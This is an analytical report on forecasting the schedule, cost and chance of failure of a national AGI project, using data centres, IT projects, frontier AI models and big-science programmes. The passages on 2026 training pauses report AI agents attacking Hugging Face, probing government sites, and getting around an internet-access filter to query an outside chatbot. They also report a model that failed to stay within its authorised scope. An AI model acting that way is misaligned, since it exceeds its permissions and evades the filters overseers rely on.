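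Colossus 2 is the better test because xAI planned it at roughly the scale of a power station. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing to 28 February 2025 and the first 239 MW of IT power to October 2025. xAI had projected that the site would reach 1 GW of facility power in 12 months. The site had 490 MW of IT power on 6 April 2026 and 946 MW on 15 June, so it must have passed 1 GW of facility power between those dates. Reaching 1 GW took 402 to 472 days instead of 365, an overrun of 10% to 29%.

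Abilene was slower. Work began in the second quarter of 2024, and the developer, Crusoe, planned to reach 1.2 GW two years later. In March 2026 Tom's Hardware still expected the last six of the eight buildings by the middle of the year. According to its *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), Oracle, which operates the site, dismissed reports of trouble and said that work was progressing as planned. Later that month *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WTOP News, gave the end of the year for the same buildings. By June Epoch was projecting 1 November, and its figures showed the site at its full planned computing power at the end of that month. If the November date held, Abilene took about 29 or 30 months instead of 24, an overrun of roughly 23%.

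In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. Its later figures mostly give IT power or computing power, so the last column below is an inference that allows 20% to 50% for overheads.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | Between 9 February and 23 March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
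| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Still below 1 GW at the end of November |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Probably still just below 1 GW at the end of November |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | Between late May and the end of November 2026 |

None of the five was clearly early, and at least three were late. The slips were small compared with the years of delay on nuclear projects, but these were short forecasts for sites already under construction. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to need fewer than four more months, and it needed between five and a little over seven. Fairwater may not be late, since Epoch had doubted from the start that it would quite reach 1 GW.

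The dates are rough because Epoch AI works partly from satellite images of cooling equipment. It says its estimates of cooling capacity could be wrong by a factor of two, although they were within a factor of 1.5 wherever it could check them against another source. Company announcements can be less accurate. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Musk announced Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW when it appeared to have only about 350 MW of cooling. A forecaster needs to know whether "operational" means one working hall or the whole site.

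For data centres, forecasting from durations is safer than forecasting from overruns, because an overrun depends on the schedule it is measured against. Colossus 1 does well on this measure only because its quoted schedule was so long, while Colossus 2 overran a schedule that few other builders would have attempted. Among the sites Epoch was tracking in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including projected dates. If a national project broke ground in January 2027 and kept within that range, it would reach 1 GW between January 2028 and about August 2030.

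Abandoned plans are harder to count because a table of finished buildings would not show them as failures. OpenAI dropped a proposed expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjoining site. The Goodnight data centre in Texas shrank from seven planned buildings to three or four, at least for a time. For a government that needed a certain amount of computing power by a certain date, losing half a site could be as serious as a long delay.

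### How the power source changes the forecast

A data centre can start work only when its buildings, chips and power supply are all ready, so its start date depends on the slowest of the three. If each has an 80% chance of being on time and the risks are independent, the chance that all three are on time is 0.8³, or 51%. A site made largely of standard parts can therefore be late because of one non-standard part, often the power supply.

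Gas turbines are the quickest option with a record at this scale. In July 2025 xAI bought a former power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The company relied heavily on rented turbines. Satellite images suggest they were connected by October, when the first computers started up. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that xAI had built in six months what took 15 months at Abilene.

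Much of the time saved came from the temporary permission. xAI says that its permanent 41-turbine, 1.2 GW plant received its permit in March 2026 after more than seven months of review. If the company had waited for that permit before running any turbines, the first computers would have started at least five months later. It could not have used grid power instead, because Colossus 2 had no utility power in 2026, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Residents of Memphis had already objected to air pollution from xAI's turbines, and a federal project might face the same opposition or have to wait for a full review.

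A grid connection avoids the need to build a power station, but it makes the schedule depend partly on a utility. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found that at least three of the seven American Stargate sites were due to use on-site gas plants to avoid long queues for a grid connection. The Abilene site, which uses both, was to start on its own gas power and then expand with grid power. Oracle has described the 350 MW gas plant there as a backup.

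Stargate's planned dates don't show that gas is faster than the grid, however. Epoch puts the time from the start of construction to completion at about three and a quarter years for the Shackelford County site in Texas, which will use its own gas plant, and about two and three-quarter years for Port Washington in Wisconsin, which will use the grid. Both are due at the end of 2028, as are three other sites, so the date looks more like a common target than five separate forecasts. Developers also tend to choose the grid where it has spare capacity. A national project that had to connect wherever it found land could wait much longer for a connection.

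An AGI project would take much longer if it had to wait for a new nuclear plant. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle power station in Georgia took about ten years from the start of construction in 2013, and the first came into service seven years late. Chips bought at the start of such a project would need replacing before the plant could power them. Reactors could supply a later stage of the project, but the first few years of computing would need existing power stations or new gas plants.

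Suppose a site's buildings and chips are ready after 15 months, roughly the pace of Colossus 2. If turbines can power the site by then, it opens after 15 months. If it has to wait for a grid connection that takes 24 months, it opens nine months late, and the idle equipment costs about $6.4 billion, at a rate of $8.5 billion a year. The owner could avoid most of that cost by ordering the chips later, but only if the utility gave a reliable connection date. If the site had to wait for a new reactor that took ten years, the forecast would be 120 months, and the speed of the other work would hardly matter.

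### Building many sites at once

A national project would probably need many large sites. Berg and Ho's larger estimate, 27 million H100-equivalents, is about 18 times the computing power of Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity, that would require about 23 GW of IT power. Berg and Ho estimated a third of that, 7.4 GW, assuming more efficient chips. The 99 data centres that Epoch tracks have 15.7 GW in total.

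Builders can learn from repetition across eighteen similar sites, as in a modular project, only if they finish some before they start others. In Nepal, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues spread the construction of schools over several years because starting them all at once would have overheated the country's small economy. The American economy is vastly larger, but few firms make large turbines and transformers. If a government and several companies all ordered at once, they could drive up prices and lengthen one another's waiting times. Forecasts based on the record of individual sites would then be too optimistic for the programme as a whole.

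Money would not necessarily solve this. Berg and Ho estimate that enough gas-fired capacity for their project would cost about $8 billion, only about 1% of three years' spending at Apollo's peak share of GDP. They expect that a government could pay extra for speed and use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first. But putting those orders first would delay other customers' orders without adding any factories. Some of those customers would be the AI companies whose computing power the government might later want to take over for the project.

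Long waits also make the original design obsolete. The Nepalese planners finished their designs before construction began, but a data centre's chips can go out of date while its power supply is still being built. Tom's Hardware cites a report that OpenAI gave up the Abilene expansion because power for it was about a year away, and Nvidia's next generation of chips would be on sale by then. A government that fixed its chip order early would have a firm baseline but old hardware. If it waited for better chips, its baseline would change with each generation.

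### Computing power is not AGI

Even a perfect forecast of construction would give only the date when the computers could start running. Past solar farm and data centre projects provide no evidence about whether those computers would then produce AGI.

Colossus 1 shows that building a data centre quickly does not guarantee that it will keep serving its original purpose. xAI built the site's first stage faster than almost anyone thought possible, in order to train its own models. In May 2026 a competitor, Anthropic, agreed to use all of the site's computing power.

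## IT systems and earlier frontier AI models as the comparison

Turning computing power into AGI is mostly software work, so forecasters can compare it with past IT projects or with earlier frontier AI models. Reliable cost figures exist for thousands of finished IT projects, such as payroll and supply-chain systems. The frontier models of the past few years are much closer in kind to an AGI project, but there is hardly any public data on what they cost.

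### Few IT projects overrun, but some overrun enormously

*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, first published in 2025, compared 5,360 IT projects with 5,651 projects of 22 other types. According to Percival's summary in *When IT Projects Go Wild*, only about 41% of the IT projects went over budget, but those that went more than 50% over budget overran by 453% on average. That is close to the 447% quoted from Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

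An overrun of 453% means a final bill of about 5.5 times the estimate. Projects like these account for more than the whole of the 73% average overrun for IT. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put their share at 18.3%, so they contribute 0.183 × 453, or about 83 percentage points, and the remaining projects must have finished under budget on average:

(73 − 83) ÷ 0.82 ≈ −12%

If a sponsor adds 73% to the estimate for an IT system, the budget will be too large in most cases and far too small if the project goes badly wrong.

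The average overrun has also risen as the sample has grown. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported a mean cost overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects, with one project in six overrunning by 200% on average. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) reported a mean of about 80% across 4,677 projects. Some of the increase may come from a different mix of projects, and a larger sample is also more likely to include the rare disasters that pull up an average.

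A single small project can noticeably raise the average overrun. One company budgeted $1,500 to customise workflow software and paid $425,000, about 280 times as much. That project alone adds 6 percentage points to the average overrun of all 4,677 projects. It also accounts for 16 points of the private sector's 40% average overrun, which distorts the comparison with the public sector's 110%, a comparison that looks relevant to a national project. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the extreme overruns of US government projects with those of company projects, they found no significant difference.

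### The mathematics of the tail

The Pareto distribution, which also fitted the worst space projects, has a simple form:

P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^a

Here X is the final cost divided by the estimate, m is the threshold where the tail begins, and a is the tail parameter, written α for the space projects. The formula applies only to projects that have passed the threshold. Percival gives 0.92 for IT.

For a project in the tail, the chance of costing more than ten times the threshold is:

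- at a = 0.92, (1 ÷ 10)^0.92, or about 12%
- at a = 2, (1 ÷ 10)², or 1%

The chances of exceeding a hundred times the threshold are 1.4% and 0.01%. If the tail began at one and a half times the estimate, it would contain 18% of IT projects, and 12% of those, or about 2% of all IT projects, would cost more than fifteen times their estimates.

A distribution has no finite average when the number of projects falls too slowly as cost rises. Suppose the tail is divided into bands, each covering costs twice as high as the one before. When a is 2, each band has a quarter as many projects as the last, at twice the cost, so it adds half as much to the average and the total approaches a finite limit. When a is 1, each band has half as many projects at twice the cost, so every band adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. When a is 0.92, each band adds about 6% more than the last.

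Chen and Wang's *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes the St Petersburg lottery, an old puzzle with the same arithmetic. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

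No government can spend an infinite amount. Chen and Wang accept that the world's money is finite but argue that infinite-mean models often fit large losses better than the alternatives. They warn that putting a ceiling on losses can give varying or even misleading results. The table shows the average cost of projects in the tail, in multiples of the threshold, if sponsors stop paying at a given ceiling.

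| Sponsors stop paying at | Average cost at a = 0.92 | Average cost at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the threshold | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 times the threshold | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times the threshold | 10.2 | 2.0 |

With the heavier tail, the average cost depends largely on when the sponsor gives up. A government that regards AGI as vital to national security might keep paying long after a company would have stopped, which would raise its average cost even if the engineering went no worse.

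### How heavy the tail is

The value of 0.92 is uncertain. In 2022, Flyvbjerg and colleagues got 1.3 from a very similar set of projects. (They print 2.3 because the exponent in their formula is one higher.) At 1.3, the average is finite, and the tail is about as heavy as the one Prince and Smart found for space projects.

The 2022 value depends heavily on where the tail starts. It was 2.2 when the analysts counted every project that went over budget, and 1.3 when they counted only those that cost at least twice their estimates. It dropped below 1 only when they started the tail somewhere between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate, where there are far fewer projects. They nevertheless concluded that the average overrun for IT "does not exist", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one stretch of the tail. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* also puts IT's parameter at 1 or less, but *Risk exchange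 under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model.

The average overrun of 453%, or 5.5 times the estimate, allows a rough check of the tail parameter. Suppose the tail starts at 1.5 times the estimate and no project exceeds 280 times, the largest ratio in the 2022 data. Projects in the tail would then cost an average of 11.2 times their estimates with a parameter of 0.92, and 5.5 times with 1.3, which matches the recorded average. So 1.3 seems to describe most of the tail better, and 0.92 is more useful as a stress test.

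Because averages are so unreliable here, Chen and Wang recommend methods based on the order of the results instead. For a cost forecast, that means using percentiles. Those above the 82nd depend on the tail parameter, as this calculation shows, again starting the tail at one and a half times the estimate:

| Chance of staying within budget | Budget needed at a = 1.3 | Budget needed at a = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
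| 82% | 1.5 times the estimate | 1.5 times the estimate |
| 90% | 2.4 times | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 4.1 times | 6.1 times |
| 99% | 14 times | 35 times |

The IT class gives a fairly reliable P80, because that figure doesn't depend on the tail parameter, but its P99 is mostly guesswork. Percival suggests holding reserves across a portfolio of IT projects and agreeing in advance when to stop a project that is running out of control. A single national AGI project would have no portfolio to spread the risk across, so a stopping rule would matter more.

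Schedule overruns have a much thinner tail than cost overruns. For the 962 projects with duration data, the tail parameter was 2.3, so the average and variance are both finite, and only about 0.5% of projects in the tail would take more than ten times the threshold. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, found that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun and that projects took an average of 24% longer than planned. A forecaster can apply an average like that to an AGI project's schedule with more confidence than the 73% average to its cost.

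A weakness of the whole class is that its projects are small. Those in the 2022 study finished between 2002 and 2014, and their average estimate was $6.6 million. The largest was about $594 million, so an AGI project with a baseline of $100 billion would be nearly 170 times as big. The tails of small, medium and large projects did not differ significantly, which is mildly reassuring, but the IT data can't show whether that holds at 170 times the size. The study also left out cancelled projects, so it is no better than the Oxford table for estimating the chance of failure.

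### How one fault can spread

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. A change to a customer database may force changes to billing, which may force changes to the accounts. They compare this to a forest fire, in which lightning strikes one clump of trees and the damage depends on how many other clumps are touching it.

They tested the idea with a simulated IT system of 300 components, roughly the number of applications that an earlier study had counted in the investment banking division of a European bank. Each component should cost one unit, so the planned budget is 300. The links between components are very uneven:

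- 148 components can't pass a problem on to any other
- 150 can pass it directly to between one and five others
- one can pass it to 25 others
- one can pass it to 75 others

In each run, the computer picked one component at random and gave it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units, with every size equally likely. The same overrun then spread to each component linked to the first, then to each component linked to those, and so on until no linked components remained. The computer calculated the total cost and repeated the process 5,000 times.

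Suppose the first overrun is 140 units. If it occurs in one of the isolated components, the system costs 440 units, 47% over budget. If it occurs in the component with 75 links, at least 76 components overrun by 140 units each, and the system costs more than 36 times its budget.

The tail of the simulated results was consistent with a Pareto distribution with a parameter of 1.5, fairly close to the 1.3 in the real data. But the simulated tail began at 28.7 times the budget, while the real one began at twice the estimate. Every simulated project had an overrun, whereas most real ones had none. The analysts also capped each component's overrun at 280 units, a limit taken from the worst project in the real data, so they had partly built the extreme results into the model. This cap also means no simulated system can cost more than 281 times its budget, which rules out an infinite average.

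The simulation therefore shows that linked faults can produce a heavy tail, but not that they caused the real overruns. The 2022 paper acknowledges that it did not test the mechanism on actual projects. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* lists four older explanations: IT is a young field, software is intangible, its goals are vague, and the people affected resist it. It suggests two more, one-off designs and hasty decisions, and concludes that its data neither prove nor disprove the older four. Vague goals and hasty decisions would be serious risks in a national race to build AGI, whatever its software looked like.

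### Whether model training works the same way

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and each step starts from the result of the last, so one faulty part can stop the run or corrupt it without anyone noticing. OpenAI's engineers gave an example in *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* (2025), a recorded discussion of how they built that model. They traced several seemingly unrelated problems to a single bug in a standard software library's function for adding up numbers.

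Engineers regularly save copies of a model during training, a defence that the simulated IT system lacked. Suppose an error enters a 100-day run on day 20 and the team notices on day 60. The team can go back to the copy from day 20 and repeat 40 days of work, so the run takes 40% longer. Without saved copies, it would have to start again and lose 60 days. To use ten times its planned computing, the team would have to repeat the whole run nine times, and someone would probably stop the work before then. Faults inside a single run are therefore unlikely to cause overruns as extreme as the worst in IT.

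An AGI project has a different route to an extreme overrun. A run can go exactly to plan and still produce a model that falls short of AGI, and the natural response is to try again with a bigger one. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of falling short and the next costs three times as much. If the first attempt costs one unit, the expected total is:

1 + (0.5 × 3) + (0.25 × 9) + … = 1 + 1.5 + 2.25 + …

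Each term is larger than the last, so the total has no limit, as in the St Petersburg lottery. If the chance of falling short were 20%, the terms would be 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on, and would add up to 2.5 units. When costs triple each time, the total is finite only if the chance of falling short is below one in three. Nobody knows the chance for AGI, but one in three would be optimistic for a goal that no one has shown to be achievable at a given price. This is a better reason than the IT data to expect a heavy tail.

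Links between separate training runs also matter. In September 2026, an incident in one of OpenAI's training runs was followed by a halt to much of the company's other work on its most capable models. The runs didn't need to share code for this to happen, because they shared a developer and its safety rules. A national project that brought several laboratories under one set of rules would create more such links, so an accident at one laboratory could stop work at all of them.

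### The delivery record of frontier models

GPT-4.5 is the clearest example of a frontier model that took longer than planned. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Wall Street Journal, 2024) reported that OpenAI intended to release a model it called Orion as GPT-5. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor at the time, had expected to see Orion around the middle of 2024. OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and each had brought new problems and disappointing results. The company released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about eight months after Microsoft had expected it. In a discussion in April 2025, its engineers recalled starting work about two years earlier. On those rough dates, a project planned to take about 15 months took 23, an overrun of around 50%.

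Other projects have ended without a release. *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (United Daily News, 2026) reports that Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026, so some of the work on the shelved model may have continued under another name. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October 2026 public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests.

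Safety concerns also interrupted training that was already under way. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and affected training for models the company was preparing to deploy. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

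The September pause was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as any testing or operation in which they used tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) links the pause to earlier incidents instead. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

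The cost of a pause depends on how much equipment it leaves idle. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for a 1 GW site, two weeks of complete idleness would cost about $330 million. The effect on the schedule could be larger. A project that lost two weeks every quarter would lose 56 days a year, and work planned for a year would take about 18% longer. Two pauses at one company in one summer are far too few to establish that rate, but older reference classes such as IT systems and space telescopes include no such pauses, because nobody had to stop building them for fear of what they might do.

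### Turning model releases into a forecast

Frontier models are the closest match to an AGI project in the kind of work involved. Their developers use the same kinds of chips, researchers and training methods as a national project would, and face the same central uncertainty about whether a given amount of computing will produce the desired abilities. They would be the obvious reference class to start from if good records existed.

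A failure rate is hard to estimate from the existing record. Developers shelved two of the three models GPT-4.5, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra, a rate of 67%. Adding GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI and Google launched in September 2026 with limited access at first, lowers the rate to two in five, or 40%. The standard 95% interval for two in five runs from about 5% to 85%. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because it assumes a random sample, and these models are in the news partly because something went wrong. A complete list would include many models that developers released without much trouble and some that they abandoned without telling anyone.

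A shelved model is also not the same as a failed project. An AGI project would probably build several generations of models and could continue after shelving one. If each of five generations had a 20% chance of being shelved, the chance of losing at least one would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), but the usual result would be a delay. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra should count as a technical failure depends on the goal. A government that wanted only a capable system might have accepted it, but one that required the system to stay within its instructions would have had to reject it. The test of completion therefore needs to cover control as well as ability.

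Costs are even harder to forecast from this class. The Wall Street Journal put the computing cost of a six-month training run at around half a billion dollars, but that was an outside estimate, and an overrun can only be measured against the developer's own budget, which companies rarely publish. They also have good commercial reasons to say little about failed experiments, which may have used more computing than the final run.

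Developers' goals are usually just as hard to pin down. OpenAI could release the model it had meant to call GPT-5 as GPT-4.5, and customers who saw only the release would have had no reason to think the company had missed a target. A company can also wait to announce a date until a model is nearly ready, so that the model looks punctual when measured from the announcement, however long the work took. Forecasters who rely on public statements will therefore tend to find that frontier models arrive on time and meet their goals.

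A government could get better data than an outside forecaster. Before committing money, it could require the laboratories it planned to fund to hand over their internal plans for every large training run they had started, including the original budgets, dates and targets, along with the results. A few dozen runs would be too few to settle the P99, but they would include the abandoned runs, which the public record mostly leaves out.

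## Big science and state computing programmes as the comparison

Big science, meaning research that needs a very large and costly instrument or organisation, has a more open record than AI development because legislatures pay for it and auditors report on it. AI developers publish too little about abandoned models for anyone to work out a failure rate. Big science projects also aim for results that nobody has obtained before, as an AGI project would. A power station may come in late and over budget, but a fusion laboratory can spend its whole budget without producing the reaction it was built to produce. Big science is therefore more useful for estimating the chance of failure than for estimating cost.

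### Four projects and their baselines

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's largest particle accelerator, built in a tunnel south of Dallas. The Human Genome Project was an effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California aims 192 laser beams at a tiny capsule of fuel to achieve ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the beams deliver. ITER, which the European Union and six other partners are building in southern France, is a fusion reactor that holds its fuel in a magnetic field. Its main goal is to produce ten times as much power as goes into heating the fuel.

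| Project | Early official plan | Latest or final cost and date | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | $5.3 billion (1987 estimate); $8.25 billion, ready in 1999 (1991 baseline) | Over $11 billion (1993 estimate); cancelled October 1993 | No |
| Human Genome Project | $3 billion, finished in 2005 | $3.8 billion in cash, about $3 billion in 1991 prices; finished April 2003 | Yes |
| NIF | $2.1 billion, ready in 2002, ignition in 2003 | $3.5 billion, ready in 2009 | Yes, in 2022 |
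| ITER | €5.9 billion in 2008 prices, first experiments in 2020 | No agreed total; research from 2034, full fusion fuel from 2039 | Not yet |

The genome project is the only one of the four that reached its goal on time. NHGRI (2003), the American institute that led it, announced its completion after about 12.5 years, 17% less than the planned 15.

The Human Genome Project's cost record is good only after allowing for inflation. The yearly American budgets in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to $3.8 billion for 1988 to 2003, 27% above the $3 billion usually given for the original plan. Converted roughly using consumer prices, the budgets from 1991 onwards come to about $3.0 billion in 1991 dollars, or $2.7 billion without the final year. The National Human Genome Research Institute puts the cost below the original budget, which is fair if most of the final year's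 money was spent on other work.

The project could also succeed without sequencing the whole genome. Its sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, but NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* puts its coverage of the whole genome at just over 90%, as close to complete as the technology of the time allowed. Researchers published the first essentially gapless human genome in 2022. If the goal had been a complete sequence, the project would have finished 17 years late instead of two years early.

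Genetic Literacy Project's *The Human Genome Project* (2024) attributes the early finish partly to a deliberate focus on developing better technology. It also helped that biologists could already read short stretches of DNA in 1990, so they needed to make a known process cheaper and repeat it millions of times.

### Finishing the instrument and obtaining the result

NIF shows most clearly that building an instrument and getting a result from it need separate forecasts. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) treats the facility as complete once its building, lasers and optics are in place and experiments can begin. The 1995 baseline set completion for 2002, and the laboratory expected ignition by 2003, so the planners had allowed about a year for a step nobody had ever achieved.

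The lasers were ready in 2009 and ignition came in December 2022. Counting from the 1995 baseline, the schedule overruns are:

instrument: (14 ÷ 7) − 1 = 100%

ignition: (27 ÷ 8) − 1 ≈ 238%

The National Ignition Facility cost $3.5 billion, an overrun of about 69%. This excludes the experiments aimed at ignition, which Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010) put at $2 billion up to September 2012. That estimate had already grown by 25%, and the experiments continued for another decade.

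Whether NIF counts as a success or a failure in a reference class depends on when the forecaster looks. Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* (2012) reported that the laboratory had missed its 30 September 2012 deadline for ignition. GAO noted that the ignition campaign ended without reaching its chief scientific goal. Anyone compiling a list of outcomes that winter would have entered NIF as a failure and would have had to change the entry ten years later.

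NIF lasted long enough to succeed partly because it was useful in the meantime. The Energy Department planned to use about 85% of NIF's experiments for nuclear weapons physics, much of which didn't depend on ignition. An AGI project might also survive a long delay if the government could use the models it built before reaching AGI.

The data centre is the instrument of an AGI project, and AGI is the result. The chance of success is therefore:

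chance of finishing the data centres × chance that they then produce AGI

If the first stage has a 90% chance of success and the second has a 50% chance, the project has a 45% chance. NIF's planners treated the second stage as a short addition to the first, and a government that expected AGI a year after switching on its computers would make the same assumption.

ITER has not yet reached the second stage, and its delay depends on which milestone the forecaster picks. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the current baseline with the one from 2016:

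| Milestone | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 9 years |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 years |
| Deuterium-tritium fuel, needed for the main goal | 2035 | 2039 | 4 years |

The first row compares unlike things. The operation planned for 2025 was a brief test at less than 1% of the full current, which the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called "really rather symbolic" in Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. Under the new plan, engineers will start later with a more complete machine. An AGI project would have many such possible milestones, so its managers could often find one that had slipped less than the others.

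ITER has done well against its latest plan, which dates from 2024, but research will start 14 years after the 2020 date in the first projections. Against the 2024 plan, ITER (2025) reported that it was somewhat ahead of schedule and spending less than expected, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) says that the sixth of the reactor vessel's nine sections was installed almost six months early.

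ITER's cost overrun is harder to measure because the partners supply most components themselves and must deliver them whatever they cost, so no single budget contains the full cost. Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) gives an initial cost of $10 billion and two later increases of $5.2 billion each, an overrun of 104%. Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* reports that ITER's previous director-general stood by a construction estimate of $22 billion, while the US Energy Department extrapolated from an American contribution of up to $6.4 billion. The United States pays one-eleventh of the construction cost, so that contribution implies a total of about $70 billion.

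The same arrangement helped to cause the overruns. According to the European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017), the 2010 schedule was based on an immature design, which ITER's central organisation then kept changing. The partners' own agencies paid most of the resulting costs, so the people ordering the changes had little financial reason to avoid them. ITER later set up a reserve fund to cover such changes and discourage them. A consortium of AI laboratories, the form of national project that the forecasting workshop considered most likely, could have the same problem if a central office set the design and each laboratory paid for its own part.

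### Why Congress cancelled one project and kept another

The Super Collider project failed before anyone could test whether the machine worked. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the Energy Department had estimated its cost at $4.4 billion when President Reagan endorsed it in January 1987. GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) traces the official estimate from $5.3 billion later in 1987 to $8.25 billion in 1991. Some early figures left out whole categories of cost, so the estimates are not strictly comparable. The department adopted the $8.25 billion baseline a few months after an internal estimate in autumn 1990 had reached $11.8 billion.

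By June 1993 GAO expected the total to exceed $11 billion. The department had left out $1.2 billion that it expected others to pay, and limits on annual funding would add between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion by stretching out the work. Adding the lower figure to the baseline is enough to pass $11 billion:

8.25 + 1.2 + 1.6 = $11.05 billion

Incomplete accounting and slow funding could therefore explain most of the late increase, without any new difficulty in the physics. Congress voted to end the project that October. GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) gives rising costs, reports of poor management and the federal deficit as the reasons. The project had spent about $2 billion and dug about 15 miles of tunnels and shafts. Closing it would cost another $568 million, not counting a refund that Texas was claiming. In 2012, physicists in Geneva used a less powerful collider to find the Higgs boson,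 one of the particles the Super Collider was meant to look for.

NIF had a similar cost overrun a few years later but was not cancelled. In 2000, GAO estimated its full cost at $3.9 billion, 88% above the 1995 baseline, while the Super Collider's $11 billion was 108% above the 1987 estimate. Congress had told the Energy Department to produce a new plan for NIF or prepare to shut it down. The department produced only an interim plan, but construction continued.

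National security probably made much of the difference. GAO had reported that the Super Collider would bring no direct security benefits, whereas the Energy Department considered NIF essential for maintaining nuclear weapons without testing them. The department could also take the extra money for NIF from its weapons budget instead of asking Congress for more. But NIF was also a much smaller project, so two cases aren't enough to tell how much each factor mattered.

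ITER's founding agreement protects it from cancellation by barring Europe, the host, from withdrawing, however far the costs rise. A government could protect an AGI project through a treaty or a defence budget, and either would make cancellation less likely but very large overruns more likely.

Delay increases the risk of cancellation for any project that depends on yearly votes. Suppose legislators have a 5% chance of ending a project each year. A project planned for seven years has a 30% chance of cancellation if it stays on schedule (1 − 0.95⁷), and a 51% chance if it takes 14 years, as NIF's construction did. A forecaster who estimates delay and failure separately will miss this connection.

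### Three state programmes in computing

The best-known state programmes to build intelligent machines or simulate a brain mostly kept to their schedules and fell short of their goals.

Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 and spent a little over ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million) on it over about ten years. The project aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language. The computers would use logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them.

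Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe reviewed the results in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). The project's parallel machines reached about 150 million logical inferences per second, within the planned range, and its researchers built an excellent system for programming them. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. Japan's computer manufacturers lost interest because customers had little use for the machines. The machines also depended on a style of programming that was unpopular abroad. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast that special hardware for logic was hard to justify.

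Fear of the Japanese project helped DARPA, the American defence research agency, win support for its Strategic Computing Initiative. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the initiative's extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA wanted machine intelligence and planned three military demonstrations: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The programme produced useful advances in chips, parallel computers and self-driving vehicles, but no machine intelligence.

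Roland and Shiman's main explanation is a failure of coordination. DARPA expected better chips to support better computers, which would run better AI software, which would make the demonstrations possible. These parts had different managers and advanced at different speeds, and a shared goal wasn't enough to make them fit together. Roland and Shiman doubt that anyone could have solved this problem. An AGI project would face the same problem if its chips, data centres and training methods had to advance together.

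The European Union chose the Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes in 2013. The initial plan was to spend more than €1 billion over ten years, and the project's best-known goal was to simulate the human brain on a computer. When the project ended in 2023, it had cost about €600 million and produced detailed brain maps, computers that imitate nerve cells and a set of shared research tools called EBRAINS, but no working simulation of a whole human brain.
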